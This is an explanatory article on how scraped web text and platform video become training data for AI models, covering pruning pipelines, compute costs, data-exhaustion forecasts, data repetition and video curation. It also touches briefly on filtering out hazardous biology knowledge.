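# Scraped Web Text and Platform Video as Training Data: What Pruning Does to Model Quality and Safety

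## What is a pretraining corpus, and what is data pruning?

A pretraining corpus is the collection of text, and sometimes of images and video, on which a developer first trains a large AI model. Companies and research groups copy billions of web pages, add code, books and academic papers where they can get them, and in some cases take video from platforms such as YouTube. They then discard most of what they collected. Data pruning means removing documents, clips or single tokens (the small units a model processes) from a corpus before training starts. Engineers call it filtering when a rule or a classifier decides what to remove. Curation covers everything a developer does to a corpus before training, including removing duplicates, changing the proportions of the mix and rewriting text. "Pruning" can also mean removing parts of a trained neural network, which is a separate practice.

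### How a model learns from text

A language model is a program that predicts the next token in a text. A token is a word or a fragment of a word, and averages about three quarters of an English word. Given "The capital of France is", the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The training software compares those probabilities with the token that came next in the original text, then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make that token more probable. Raw web pages can be used for training because the text itself supplies the correct answers, so nobody has to label it.

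Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. For one token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, so it is about 0.7 if that probability was one half and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. A model's overall loss is the average over a large body of unseen text, and lower is better. Some researchers instead report perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026), a model guessing at random from the vocabulary would have a loss of about 10.8, while a model with a billion parameters reached 3.37 after training on a small sample of the web. A loss of 3.37 corresponds to a perplexity of about 29, which means the model was roughly as uncertain as if it were choosing among 29 equally likely tokens.

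A developer with more computing time than text can train on the same corpus more than once. Each full pass is called an epoch. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, trained the 7-billion-parameter version of its OLMo 2 model for one epoch, or 4 trillion tokens. It trained the 32-billion-parameter version on 6 trillion tokens of the same mix, or about one and a half epochs, according to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for working out which texts a model trained on.

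All this happens in pretraining, the first and largest stage. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that it takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model, which only continues text. Given a question, a base model may answer it or may write more questions, since web pages contain both. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant by training it further on examples of good answers and rewarding outputs that people or automatic checks approve. Many developers now add a shorter stage between the two, called mid-training, which uses selected material that leans towards mathematics, code and questions with worked answers.

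The training stages differ greatly in size. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, released the data and code for every stage of the Allen Institute's next model. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens and mid-training used 100 billion. Post-training used 45 billion, according to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026). For the 32-billion-parameter model, everything before post-training took about 47 days, and post-training took about 9. A decision about what to remove before pretraining therefore applies to over a hundred times as much text as post-training uses.

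### From web page to corpus

Few developers are this open. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) complain in *DataComp-LM* that even companies that give away their models, such as the makers of Llama, Mistral and Gemma, describe the training data only in broad terms. Most public knowledge about pruning therefore comes from open projects, and Olmo 3 is a convenient one to follow.

Suppose someone posts a guide to truing a bicycle wheel. It enters the supply of training data when a crawler, a program that visits web addresses and saves their contents, reaches the page. The main public source of crawled pages is Common Crawl, a foundation that releases a new crawl roughly every month. Its November 2026 crawl holds 2.2 billion pages. Much of each crawl comes from addresses that earlier crawls had already reached, so the wheel guide may enter the archive many times over the years. Of the 2.16 billion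 pages announced in Common Crawl's *May 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026), only 668 million came from new addresses.

The crawler saves the page's code, with the guide's text among menus, scripts and cookie notices. Extraction software strips this down to plain text. In the May crawl, the raw captures fill 86 tebibytes compressed, and Common Crawl's own plain-text version fills less than 6. The choice of extraction software affects how well the model performs. Li and colleagues trained models that differed only in the extraction software and scored them on 22 tasks, where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. The model trained on Common Crawl's ready-made text scored 20.7, and the one trained on text from a stricter extractor scored 24.1.

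The Olmo 3 pipeline then applies rules to drop pages that come from blocklisted spam and adult sites, are too short or too long, are full of symbols, or repeat themselves. A small classifier identifies each page's language, and the pipeline keeps only English pages, so a Portuguese guide to the same wheel would be dropped. Next, the pipeline removes exact duplicates, then near-duplicates that differ only in a header or footer, and then long passages that recur across the collection.

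Each remaining document gets a topic label and a quality score. The score comes from a quality classifier, a small model that rates how closely a document resembles examples the developers have chosen as good. Ettinger and colleagues sorted their documents into 24 topics, split each topic into 20 quality tiers, and chose how much to take from each tier. They took nothing from the lowest tiers and included documents near the top up to seven times.

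| Step in the Olmo 3 pipeline | Web documents left |
|---|---|
| Text extracted from 104 crawls | 252.6 billion |
| Rules and English check | 38.8 billion |
| Exact copies removed | 12.8 billion |
| Near-copies removed | 9.8 billion |
| Repeated passages removed | 9.7 billion |
| Scored and sampled | 3.15 billion |

About one document in eighty survives. The rules and the language check remove some 214 billion documents, and deduplication removes another 29 billion. Only the last step ranks distinct English texts against each other, and about a third of the documents that reach it pass, so the overall survival rate doesn't measure how much of the web is worth reading. The surviving documents supply 4.5 trillion tokens, roughly three quarters of the final mix. Most of the rest is academic papers and code.

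Li and colleagues pruned more heavily. They started with DCLM-Pool, which contains everything Common Crawl gathered before 2023, a total of 200 billion documents, or 240 trillion tokens. Their finished corpus, DCLM-Baseline, contains about 3.8 trillion tokens, or 1.6 percent of the pool. Both are public, so other researchers can test different pruning methods on the same raw data.

### What a token costs

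Researchers estimate the computation that a training run needs with a simple product:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The unit of compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction, and in about four more operations when the training software works out how to adjust it. Repeated text counts again, so a second epoch takes as much compute as the first.

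The smallest model in Li and colleagues' experiments has 412 million parameters and trains on 8.2 billion tokens. Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, which comes to about 2.0 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for this model, or 26 hours on a single H100, a common data-centre chip. The same calculation for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, which was pretrained on 5.5 trillion tokens, gives about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, some fifty thousand times as much.

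The formula has no term for the quality of the text, so a token of spam takes exactly as much compute to train on as a token from a textbook. For that smallest model, Li and colleagues provide a pool of 469 billion tokens, but the compute budget covers only 8.2 billion, so someone has to choose which tokens to use.

### Three reasons to prune

The oldest reason to prune is to get a more capable model from the same compute by choosing the most useful tokens for a limited budget. The removed text may be harmless, but less useful than the text that replaces it. Li and colleagues show how much this choice can matter. They trained one 7-billion-parameter model on 280 billion tokens of DCLM-Baseline and another on the same number of tokens from FineWeb-Edu, a rival corpus of educational web pages. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of school and professional subjects, the first scored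 50.8 percent and the second 37.3 percent. Blind guessing would score about 25 percent. The teams behind the two corpora had both pruned heavily, so the gap comes from how they chose what to keep.

A developer may instead want to change how the model behaves, meaning what it tends to write when many continuations are possible. Usually, the developer removes insults and threats from the corpus in the hope that the model will produce fewer of them. Exam scores don't measure whether this worked, so researchers give the model prompts likely to elicit abuse and count how often it responds abusively. A model can pass this test and still define slurs accurately when asked.

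More recently, data pruning has also been used to keep a model from learning about a particular subject. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) lists five objectives of data selection, including better performance and less bias and toxicity, but not this one. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained models of 6.9 billion parameters on a corpus filtered to remove material related to biological weapons. Their stricter filter removed every document with two or more terms from a biology blocklist, about 8 percent of the pretraining documents. The resulting models did poorly on questions about the removed subject, and the researchers observed no loss in unrelated abilities.

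*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), which tests removing single tokens as well as whole documents, gives the usual reason for not relying on teaching the finished model to refuse. Refusal training leaves the ability in the base model, where a cleverly worded prompt or further training can bring it back out. Pruning meant to remove an ability also has to meet a stricter standard than pruning for the other two purposes, because the developer must consider what a determined person could extract, whereas a developer who wants fewer insults is concerned with what ordinary users will see.

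A filter that serves one of these purposes can work against another. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters on differently pruned corpora. When they removed the 9 percent of documents that a quality classifier rated worst, average performance on question-answering tasks rose by 2.5 percent. Quality filtering also made the models produce more toxic text. Removing toxic documents reduced toxic output but also lowered question-answering performance, by 2.7 percent with the strictest filter, which left 61 percent of the data. Some of that drop may come from having less text.

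Removing low-quality documents raised toxic output partly because high-quality text isn't always polite. In one of the two corpora that Longpre and colleagues used, books scored high on quality but were also unusually profane and sexually explicit. This doesn't fully explain the increase, because removing the *best*-rated documents also raised toxic output. Toxicity filters don't catch dangerous knowledge either, because they screen for abusive language, which a virology paper doesn't contain.

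All pruning also has the drawback of shrinking the supply of training data. A common rule of thumb calls for about 20 training tokens per parameter, so a model with a trillion parameters would need 20 trillion. DCLM-Baseline has 3.8 trillion, and Mohri and colleagues calculate that it falls short even if the developer repeats it. They argue that, with enough compute, it is best not to filter at all. Their evidence is loss and benchmark scores, which don't show whether anyone would want the behaviour or knowledge of a model trained on unfiltered data.

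Does a developer who wants more capable models still need more scraped text and video? And how does removing some of the scraped data affect a model's abilities, behaviour and knowledge?

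## Is more scraped text still needed to make models more capable?

Developers add computing power much faster than people add text to the web. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) estimate that web text grows about 3 percent a year, while pretraining compute grows about fourfold. Over five years, that is 16 percent more text and roughly a thousand times more compute. A developer who keeps to about 20 training tokens per parameter increases model size and text in equal proportion, so four times the compute needs twice the text, and five years of such growth need 32 times the text. The web won't supply that much, so the value of another scrape depends on how soon the existing text runs short and how much more developers can get out of it.

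### How much text the web holds

The best-known forecast comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) expected developers to use up the supply of high-quality text by 2024. In their revised paper (2024), they moved the middle estimate to 2028, with an 80 percent interval from 2026 to 2032.

The 2022 estimate of the stock of high-quality text was about 10 trillion tokens, split roughly evenly between scraped pages and curated material such as books and scientific papers. The estimate later rose because of new research, not because the web had suddenly grown. Researchers found that carefully filtered web pages can train better models than curated collections, which raised the estimate about fivefold. They also found that a model can train on the same text several times with little loss, which multiplied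 it by a further two to five. The new estimate of the effective stock was about 300 trillion tokens, with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

Villalobos and colleagues used the size of Google's index to estimate how much text is on the part of the web that search engines reach. They estimated that the index holds 250 billion pages, though the true number could be anywhere from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. The average page in Common Crawl has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes, so these central values give about 440 trillion tokens. The published median, from a simulation that varies each factor, is 510 trillion.

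As a check, Villalobos and colleagues also estimated how much text people produce. Using statistics from the large platforms, they estimated that internet users uploaded between 180 trillion and 500 trillion tokens in 2024. They scaled that by the number of users in each year and added up the years to get 3,100 trillion tokens. They treat this total as an upper bound because it includes pages that no search engine lists.

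Much of the indexed text is of little use for training. One estimate, based on published pruning experiments, is that a developer could use between 10 and 40 percent of deduplicated web text without a significant loss in performance. The midpoint, 25 percent of 510 trillion tokens, is about 130 trillion. On these figures, more than half of the 300 trillion token "stock" comes from counting the same text more than once.

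The supply of text grows slowly. Villalobos and colleagues estimated growth of between 0 and 10 percent a year. Google's index seems to have stayed about the same size for a decade, perhaps because old pages disappear about as fast as new ones appear. Training sets had been growing much faster, by a factor of 2.4 a year, and the largest in 2024 had about 10 trillion tokens. At that pace, they would reach 300 trillion in just under four years. Training a model of the ideal size on that much text would take about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Many developers instead train smaller models on more text, because small models are cheaper to run. If they used five times the usual number of tokens per parameter, they would exhaust the stock in 2027, and at a hundred times they would have exhausted it in 2025.

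Running out of text wouldn't stop progress at once. Developers could keep enlarging their models on a fixed 300 trillion tokens, and Villalobos and colleagues calculate that this would be equivalent to up to another hundredfold increase in compute before the gains level off. The 300 trillion also excludes images and video. The estimate for video is 1,350 trillion text-token equivalents, at an assumed 30 tokens per second, which implies about 1.4 million years of footage. Only experiments can show whether a second of video teaches a language model as much as 30 tokens of text.

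Late 2026 falls inside the forecast window, and at least one leading company seems to be well short of the limit. The Chinese report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026) says that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed in December that most Claude models released in 2026 each took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. That is less than a five-hundredth of the compute that would exhaust the stock. At 20 tokens per parameter, 10²⁶ FLOP is enough for about 18 trillion tokens. At 200 tokens per parameter, roughly the ratio Meta used for its 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, it is enough for about 58 trillion. Either amount would fit within the 130 trillion tokens of usable web text without repetition. These token counts are inferred from compute, however, and other companies may train on much more.

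Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) write in *Thinking Augmented Pre-Training* that frontier models have already largely exhausted the human-written text on the web. Whether that is right depends on the quality of text a developer requires. Developers who accept only text as good as DCLM-Baseline already don't have enough.

### Training on the same text again

The simplest substitute for new text is to train on the existing text again. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) trained more than 400 models, the largest with about 9 billion parameters, to measure how useful repeated tokens are. One of their largest models trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens. Its loss on unseen text was only 0.5 percent higher than that of an identical model that trained once on 178 billion tokens. They found no difference on practical tasks between repeated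 and new text for up to four epochs.

They fitted a formula to their results that converts repeated text into an equivalent amount of fresh text:

effective tokens = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

Here U is the number of unique tokens and R is the number of repeats after the first pass. R* is a constant for how fast repetition loses its value, which Muennighoff and colleagues estimated at about 15. Each repeat is worth roughly one-fifteenth less than the one before, so the second pass over a corpus is worth about 97 percent as much as the same amount of fresh text, the fourth 85 percent and the sixteenth 38 percent.

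Suppose a developer trains for four epochs on the 3.8 trillion tokens of DCLM-Baseline. R is then 3, so R/R* is 0.2 and the expression in brackets is about 0.181. Multiplying by 15 gives 2.72, so the three repeats add about 10.3 trillion tokens (2.72 × 3.8 trillion). Adding the first pass brings the total to about 14.1 trillion, although the model has processed 15.2 trillion.

| Passes over 3.8 trillion tokens | Tokens processed (trillions) | Equivalent fresh tokens (trillions) |
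|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| 4 | 15.2 | 14.1 |
| 6 | 22.8 | 20.0 |
| 16 | 60.8 | 39.8 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 60.8 |

Training on the corpus six times matches training once on 20 trillion fresh tokens, the amount a trillion-parameter model needs by the usual rule of thumb. The repeated passes take about 14 percent more compute than the fresh text would. However many times the corpus is repeated, it can't match more than 60.8 trillion fresh tokens, which is 16 times its size.

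The table's estimate for the trillion-parameter model is slightly too optimistic. Muennighoff and colleagues found that when a model is too large for its supply of unique text, the surplus parameters lose value faster than repeated tokens do. By the rule of thumb, 3.8 trillion unique tokens are enough for about 190 billion parameters, so a trillion-parameter model would do worse after six passes over them than after training on 20 trillion fresh tokens. The estimate is also a long extrapolation, because none of the runs behind the formula processed more than 900 billion tokens.

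Developers who are short of prose can also train on computer code. Muennighoff and colleagues found that mixing Python code into the training text could double the number of effective tokens, even though they tested the models only on natural-language tasks.

### Getting more out of a fixed corpus

According to the formula, extra passes eventually become useless, but in practice they become harmful, because the model starts to memorise its training text and gets worse at predicting anything else. Muennighoff and colleagues saw this problem, called overfitting, in some of their runs, such as those with 44 epochs, and acknowledged that the formula doesn't account for it.

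Kim and colleagues studied how good a model could get if compute were unlimited but text were limited to 200 million tokens from the web. With ordinary settings, training for more epochs or adding parameters eventually made the models worse, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

Much of the trouble came from setting weight decay too low. Weight decay pulls every parameter slightly towards zero throughout training, which makes memorisation harder. Developers usually set it to 0.1, but the best value for the larger models was about 30 times higher. With that change, loss fell steadily as the models grew, and Kim and colleagues projected that it would level off at 3.43 for an infinitely large model.

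Kim and colleagues reduced the loss further by training several models separately and averaging their predictions, a method called ensembling. The models had the same design but started from different random values and were trained on the text in different orders. An ensemble of three models with 300 million parameters each had a lower loss than the 3.43 projected for a single model of any size. A possible explanation, taken from earlier theoretical work, is that a single model tends to learn only one of several useful patterns in the data, and models trained separately learn different ones.

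Kim and colleagues estimated that the ordinary recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to reach the same loss as all of these methods combined. Running an ensemble takes a lot of compute because every member has to process every prompt, but a developer can train one small model to imitate it. The researchers did this with an ensemble of eight, and the small model kept 83 percent of the improvement. In a separate test, they trained an existing model further on mathematical web pages. An ensemble trained on 4 billion tokens beat the standard method applied to all 73 billion.

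Two papers from June 2026 test whether altering the text during training can bring further gains. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) started from models that already had strong weight decay. They trained the models to predict the next token both from the original passage and from a copy with some tokens blanked out. The improvement was equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much unique text.

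Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained a 150-million-parameter model on the same 75 million tokens for many epochs. With plain repetition, loss reached a minimum of 4.015 at epoch 16 and rose afterwards. They then replaced a small share of the input tokens with random ones, ran some passages backwards and sometimes made the model predict a token further ahead. Together these changes lowered the minimum to 3.805, equivalent to choosing the next token from about 45 equally likely candidates instead of 55. Stronger weight decay might have achieved some of the same gain, since Chen and colleagues used 0.033, while Kim and colleagues had found 0.8 to be best for a model of the same size.

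None of this is certain to carry over to a frontier model. Kim and colleagues used 200 million tokens, about one nineteen-thousandth of DCLM-Baseline. They also tested larger samples, and the trend they fitted predicts that the advantage will persist, but the 5.17 figure is itself a projection to unlimited compute. The standard scaling formula treats a shortage of text as a penalty that is the same for small and large models. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, the penalty grew with the size of the model, and a formula that allowed for this fitted their results better than the one from Muennighoff and colleagues. A frontier model is hundreds of times larger than any model Xu and colleagues trained, so a shortage of fresh text may hurt it more than the table above suggests.

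### Synthetic text

A developer who runs short of human writing can generate more data. The cheapest kind comes from simple programs and contains no language. Earlier researchers had reported that training briefly on such data, before any real text, improved language models. Their data included long strings of nested brackets and patterns that spread across a grid according to fixed rules. They hoped a model would learn to keep track of structure and then apply that skill to language.

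Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining*, tested this with total compute held constant, so using artificial patterns left less compute for real text. Models trained partly on artificial data never predicted real text better than models trained only on real text. Even with only 100 million tokens of real text, repeating it gave a lower loss than any synthetic alternative. The researchers also reproduced an earlier success, a 5.4 percent improvement in perplexity, but it vanished once they chose better starting values for the model's parameters. Artificial patterns did help when the extra compute was free and real text was very scarce, but the benefit was gone by 1 billion tokens. The models forgot what they had learned from the patterns once training on real text began, and the researchers suspect that mixing in synthetic data gradually would work better.

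Text that a language model writes about a human document is more promising. Wang and colleagues prompted an existing model to write out how an expert would think through each of a set of web pages, then trained on the pages with this commentary attached. A model with 8 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens of this material averaged 43.9 percent on five tests of mathematics, reading and general knowledge, compared with 26.2 percent for an identical model trained on 100 billion tokens of ordinary pages. The researchers estimate that the commentary cuts the number of tokens needed for a given level of performance by a factor of three.

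They also directly compared expanding the text with repeating it. Two models started with the same 10 billion tokens of original text, and each had a training budget of 40 billion tokens. One trained on the original text four times and its scores levelled off, while the other trained on the expanded version once and its scores kept rising.

Their comparison with Llama 3.1, a model of the same size that Meta trained on 15 trillion tokens, or 150 times as many, helps show how far this method can replace scraping. The model trained on expanded text scored slightly higher than Llama on school mathematics problems (50.1 percent against 47.0) but much lower on the broader MMLU exam (46.7 percent against 57.6). This would be expected if written-out reasoning teaches a model to work through problems but can't supply facts that the original pages lack. The corpus in these experiments also leaned heavily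 towards mathematics. The model that wrote the commentary had itself learned from a large scraped corpus, so its explanations may have passed on some of the benefit of that earlier scraping.

### The fall in loss during 2026

In November 2026, OpenAI published a record of how well its base models predict a fixed sample of its own code, which it kept out of training. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that developers should use perplexity, or equivalently loss, to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while recent models are below 0.8. These losses are far lower than those above because code is much more predictable than web text.

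Most of the improvement is recent. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, fits two straight lines to the record. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and then about seven times as fast, by about 0.156 a year.

Part of the change may come from how OpenAI measured it. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the published figures may not correct for this. OpenAI also concedes that the sample of code is small. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact, which Mowshowitz doubts. The general trend is harder to dismiss because the losses of Anthropic's models have also fallen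 since 2023, according to figures Kaplan published in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026).

The record is good evidence that pretraining still makes models better, but much weaker evidence that developers need more scraped text. A supply of web text that grows by around 3 percent a year can't by itself explain a sevenfold acceleration. OpenAI may have bought or generated new data, pruned its corpus differently, improved its training methods or used more compute. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would at least separate the effect of compute from the other explanations. He also thinks the share of code in the training mix is a likely source of gains. Since the test consists of code, a larger share of code could lower the loss without making the models better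 at predicting ordinary prose.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, ran a small experiment outside the companies to separate the contribution of data from that of training methods. They paired public training corpora from each year between 2019 and 2025 with the public training recipes of those years. They found that better corpora had cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes by a factor of 3.7. The largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, enough for about 6 billion tokens at the usual ratio of tokens to parameters. Modern corpora contain hundreds of times more than that, so a larger scrape could help in these runs only by giving the people who build the corpus more text to select from. The tests were fairly easy, and the balance between data and methods may differ at the scale of a frontier model.

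Estimates for the field as a whole are less precise. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that better algorithms and data together cut the compute needed for the same capability several-fold each year. It also reports that changing the statistical assumptions can shift some estimates by almost a factor of ten.

Pretraining is also only part of what makes a finished model capable. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives their capability scores as 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that rewards a model for successful answers. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, found that among downloadable models whose base models had the same perplexity, capability still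 rose about half as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier. If that holds for the leading companies, they could make about half as much progress as they have recently without improving pretraining, and therefore without new scraped text. For the other half, Patel and Han's results suggest that choosing better text matters more than collecting more, at least until a developer has used up the good text it already holds.

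## How do platform videos become training data?

Video platforms hold a lot of speech and images that no web page contains. Suppose the guide to truing a bicycle wheel were a YouTube video in which a mechanic points at a spoke and says "tighten this one a quarter turn". A developer could copy YouTube's existing subtitles, transcribe the audio with speech-recognition software, or keep the still images (frames) that make up the video.

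### Subtitles, transcripts and frames

Subtitles and transcripts are ordinary text, so they go into a language model's corpus alongside web pages. Subtitles are very easy to collect, but only some videos have good ones. Transcription works on any video with speech, but it takes more computing power and introduces recognition errors. Both kinds of text leave out tone of voice and anything that isn't said aloud. If a mechanic points to a spoke and says "tighten this one," the text doesn't show which spoke the mechanic meant.

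Developers use frames from videos to train models that recognise actions, answer questions about a video, or generate video from a written description. Frames from a video about adjusting a wheel show the spokes but leave out the spoken instructions. They can also lose the movement. *Mid-Training Language Models on Raw Video* (2026) trained a language model on YouTube footage and kept one frame every five seconds, which is too few to show a hand turning a spoke key.

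Speech yields little text. At 150 words a minute, an hour of continuous talk comes to about 12,000 tokens, so a million hours would yield about 12 billion, or 0.3 percent of the DCLM-Baseline web corpus. Frames yield far more tokens, because the software divides each picture into patches and turns them into tokens. The dataset in *Mid-Training Language Models on Raw Video* has 7 million clips of 16 frames each, or roughly 155,000 hours of footage, and comes to 64.4 billion tokens. That is about 35 times as many tokens per second as speech, even at one frame every five seconds. But a patch of blue sky also counts as a token, so the totals don't show how much a model can learn from each source.

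### Who has used YouTube

The best-documented collection of subtitles is YouTube Subtitles, part of a public training corpus called the Pile. EleutherAI, an open research group, built the Pile for open language models and collected the subtitles with a script from 2020 that requested them from YouTube. The news site Proof News counted subtitles from 173,536 videos on more than 48,000 channels. The videos include lectures from MIT and Harvard, BBC and Wall Street Journal videos, late-night talk shows and 337 videos by the entertainer PewDiePie, according to heise online's *AI companies used subtitles from thousands of YouTube videos for model training*.

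Apple, NVIDIA, Salesforce and Anthropic all trained models on the Pile, so none of them had to download anything from YouTube. In reply to the investigation, an Anthropic spokesperson said that YouTube's terms cover direct use of the platform, which is distinct from using the Pile, and referred questions about possible violations to the people who made the dataset. The YouTube creators whose words were in it told reporters that nobody had asked their permission.

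In April 2024, news reports said that OpenAI had made its own transcripts of over a million hours of YouTube videos to train its language models. By the estimate above, these transcripts would make up only a small share of a modern corpus, but they may have supplied conversational speech and spoken explanations that are rare in writing.

Google owns YouTube, so it doesn't need to scrape the site. In 2025 it confirmed to CNBC that it trains AI models on a subset of YouTube's videos, and said it honours its agreements with creators and media companies.

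One of the main research collections for video frames is YT-Temporal-1B, which a university and industry team released in 2022. It has about 20 million public YouTube videos, but only 17 million were still online by 2026, when *Mid-Training Language Models on Raw Video* used it. Because the videos have to be downloaded from YouTube, the dataset available to new researchers shrinks each year. A text corpus such as DCLM-Baseline contains the text itself, so later researchers can train on exactly the same material.

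### From links to captioned clips

Hochlehnert, Nezhurina and colleagues (2026) collected a much larger set, described in *LAION-BVD*. They searched every Common Crawl release up to March 2024 for links to videos and found 4.7 billion candidates, of which 1.3 billion led to YouTube, Vimeo or Dailymotion. They tried to download 130 million videos, using 2,000 virtual servers and sending the requests through home internet connections, and obtained 80 million. The videos total 13.5 million hours, and about 97 percent of them came from YouTube.

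Turning these videos into training examples took several more steps, which the team applied to a random sample of 2.4 million:

1. The software discarded videos shorter than 10 seconds or longer than 30 minutes.
2. It compared neighbouring frames and cut the video wherever the picture changed abruptly, so that each clip showed one continuous scene.
3. It measured movement between frames and removed clips in which nothing visibly changed, such as a song playing over an album cover.
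4. A small vision-language model looked at up to 32 frames from each remaining clip and described it in 20 words or fewer.

The result was 55 million clips with an average length of 11 seconds, or 168,000 hours. 2.4 million videos at the collection's average length of 10 minutes would run about 400,000 hours, so the clips contain roughly 40 percent of the footage. Much of the loss probably comes from the 30-minute limit, since a few very long videos account for a large share of the hours.

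A model that links video to language can learn only what its captions describe. A 20-word caption might include that a mechanic is adjusting a bicycle wheel, but would probably leave out which spoke to turn or how far. The captioning model's mistakes also pass into the training data. Hochlehnert and colleagues captioned the sound of 10 million clips separately, in 10 words or fewer, to train models that match sounds with descriptions.

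Developers of video generators usually prune further. They use text-detection software to drop clips covered in subtitles or logos, which a generator would otherwise learn to draw, and they remove near-duplicate clips. Many also score clips for sharpness or visual appeal and keep the highest-scoring ones.

Hochlehnert and colleagues added no safety filter when they collected the videos, reasoning that the platforms already moderate harmful content. But YouTube's moderators judge what viewers may watch, without considering whether it is suitable for training a model. A conspiracy theorist's monologue that breaks no rule stays online and could be collected. Hochlehnert and colleagues acknowledge that the collection may contain biases and stereotypes, which a model trained on it can inherit.

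### Choosing clips by resemblance

After cutting and captioning clips, developers still have to decide which ones are worth training on. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) gives figures for a more selective method. V-JEPA 2 is a video model from Meta that learns without captions. During training, the software hides parts of a clip, and the model predicts an abstract description of what they contain.

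The team started with YT-Temporal-1B, cut its videos at scene changes and discarded scenes shorter than four seconds, which left 316 million scenes. An image model then converted the middle frame of each scene into an embedding, a list of numbers designed so that similar pictures get similar lists. The software grouped scenes with similar embeddings into 1.5 million clusters.

To decide which clusters to keep, Assran and colleagues used four smaller datasets that other researchers had assembled by hand: Kinetics (human actions), Something-Something (hands moving objects), COIN (step-by-step tasks) and EpicKitchen (cooking filmed from the cook's viewpoint). They assigned every scene in these datasets to its nearest cluster and discarded the clusters that received none. About 210,000 clusters, or 14 percent, remained. These were larger than average and held 115 million scenes, about 36 percent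 of the total, although that count includes some duplicates. This was meant to remove noisy material such as cartoons and clip art.

The surviving clusters didn't all have the same chance of appearing in training. The team gave each cluster *c* a sampling weight:

w(c) = Σ w(d) × N(d,c) / N(d)

The sum runs over the four hand-made datasets. N(d,c) / N(d) is the share of dataset *d* that fell into cluster *c*, and w(d) is the importance of that dataset. The team set w(d) at 0.7 for Kinetics, 0.125 each for Something-Something and COIN, and 0.05 for EpicKitchen. If one ten-thousandth of Kinetics fell into a cluster and nothing from the other three datasets did, the cluster's weight would be 0.7 × 0.0001, or 0.00007. That is about 15 times what it would be if all 210,000 clusters were equally likely.

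This works much like a quality classifier for text, except that the chosen examples are short clips of people doing things. The software evaluates a single frame from each scene, so it can't detect whether the movement is interesting.

### Does the selection help?

Assran and colleagues trained two 300-million-parameter models for the same number of steps, one on the full YT-Temporal-1B and one on the curated version. They froze each model and trained a small classifier on top of it for each test. The model trained on the curated version had an average accuracy 1.4 percentage points higher than the other. For comparison, increasing the training data from 2 million to 22 million videos in a related experiment raised average accuracy by 1.0 percentage point.

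Results on four of the tests, in percent correct, show where the gain came from:

| Test | 300M parameters, uncurated | 300M, curated | 1B parameters, uncurated | 1B, curated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COIN | 83.2 | 86.5 | 86.4 | 88.4 |
| Something-Something | 70.9 | 73.1 | 73.6 | 74.8 |
| Kinetics | 82.9 | 84.6 | 85.1 | 86.5 |
| ImageNet | 80.6 | 80.8 | 81.8 | 81.7 |

The first three tests come from datasets that the team had used to choose the clips. Scores hardly moved on ImageNet, a test of recognising objects in photographs, which the team had not used for this. The researchers kept the test videos out of the training pool, so the models weren't memorising answers. But the evidence suggests that selection made the models better at the kinds of scene it selected for, which is a narrower benefit than a general improvement on video.

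The advantage of curation was also smaller for the larger model, and it almost vanished when the team mixed the YouTube clips with images and hand-picked videos. Curating the YouTube clips in this mixture made the 300-million-parameter model score slightly worse on COIN and Something-Something. Curation mattered more in long training runs. Models trained on the mixture with curated or uncurated YouTube clips performed similarly for the first 180,000 steps. After that, the model with uncurated clips stopped improving and began to get worse.

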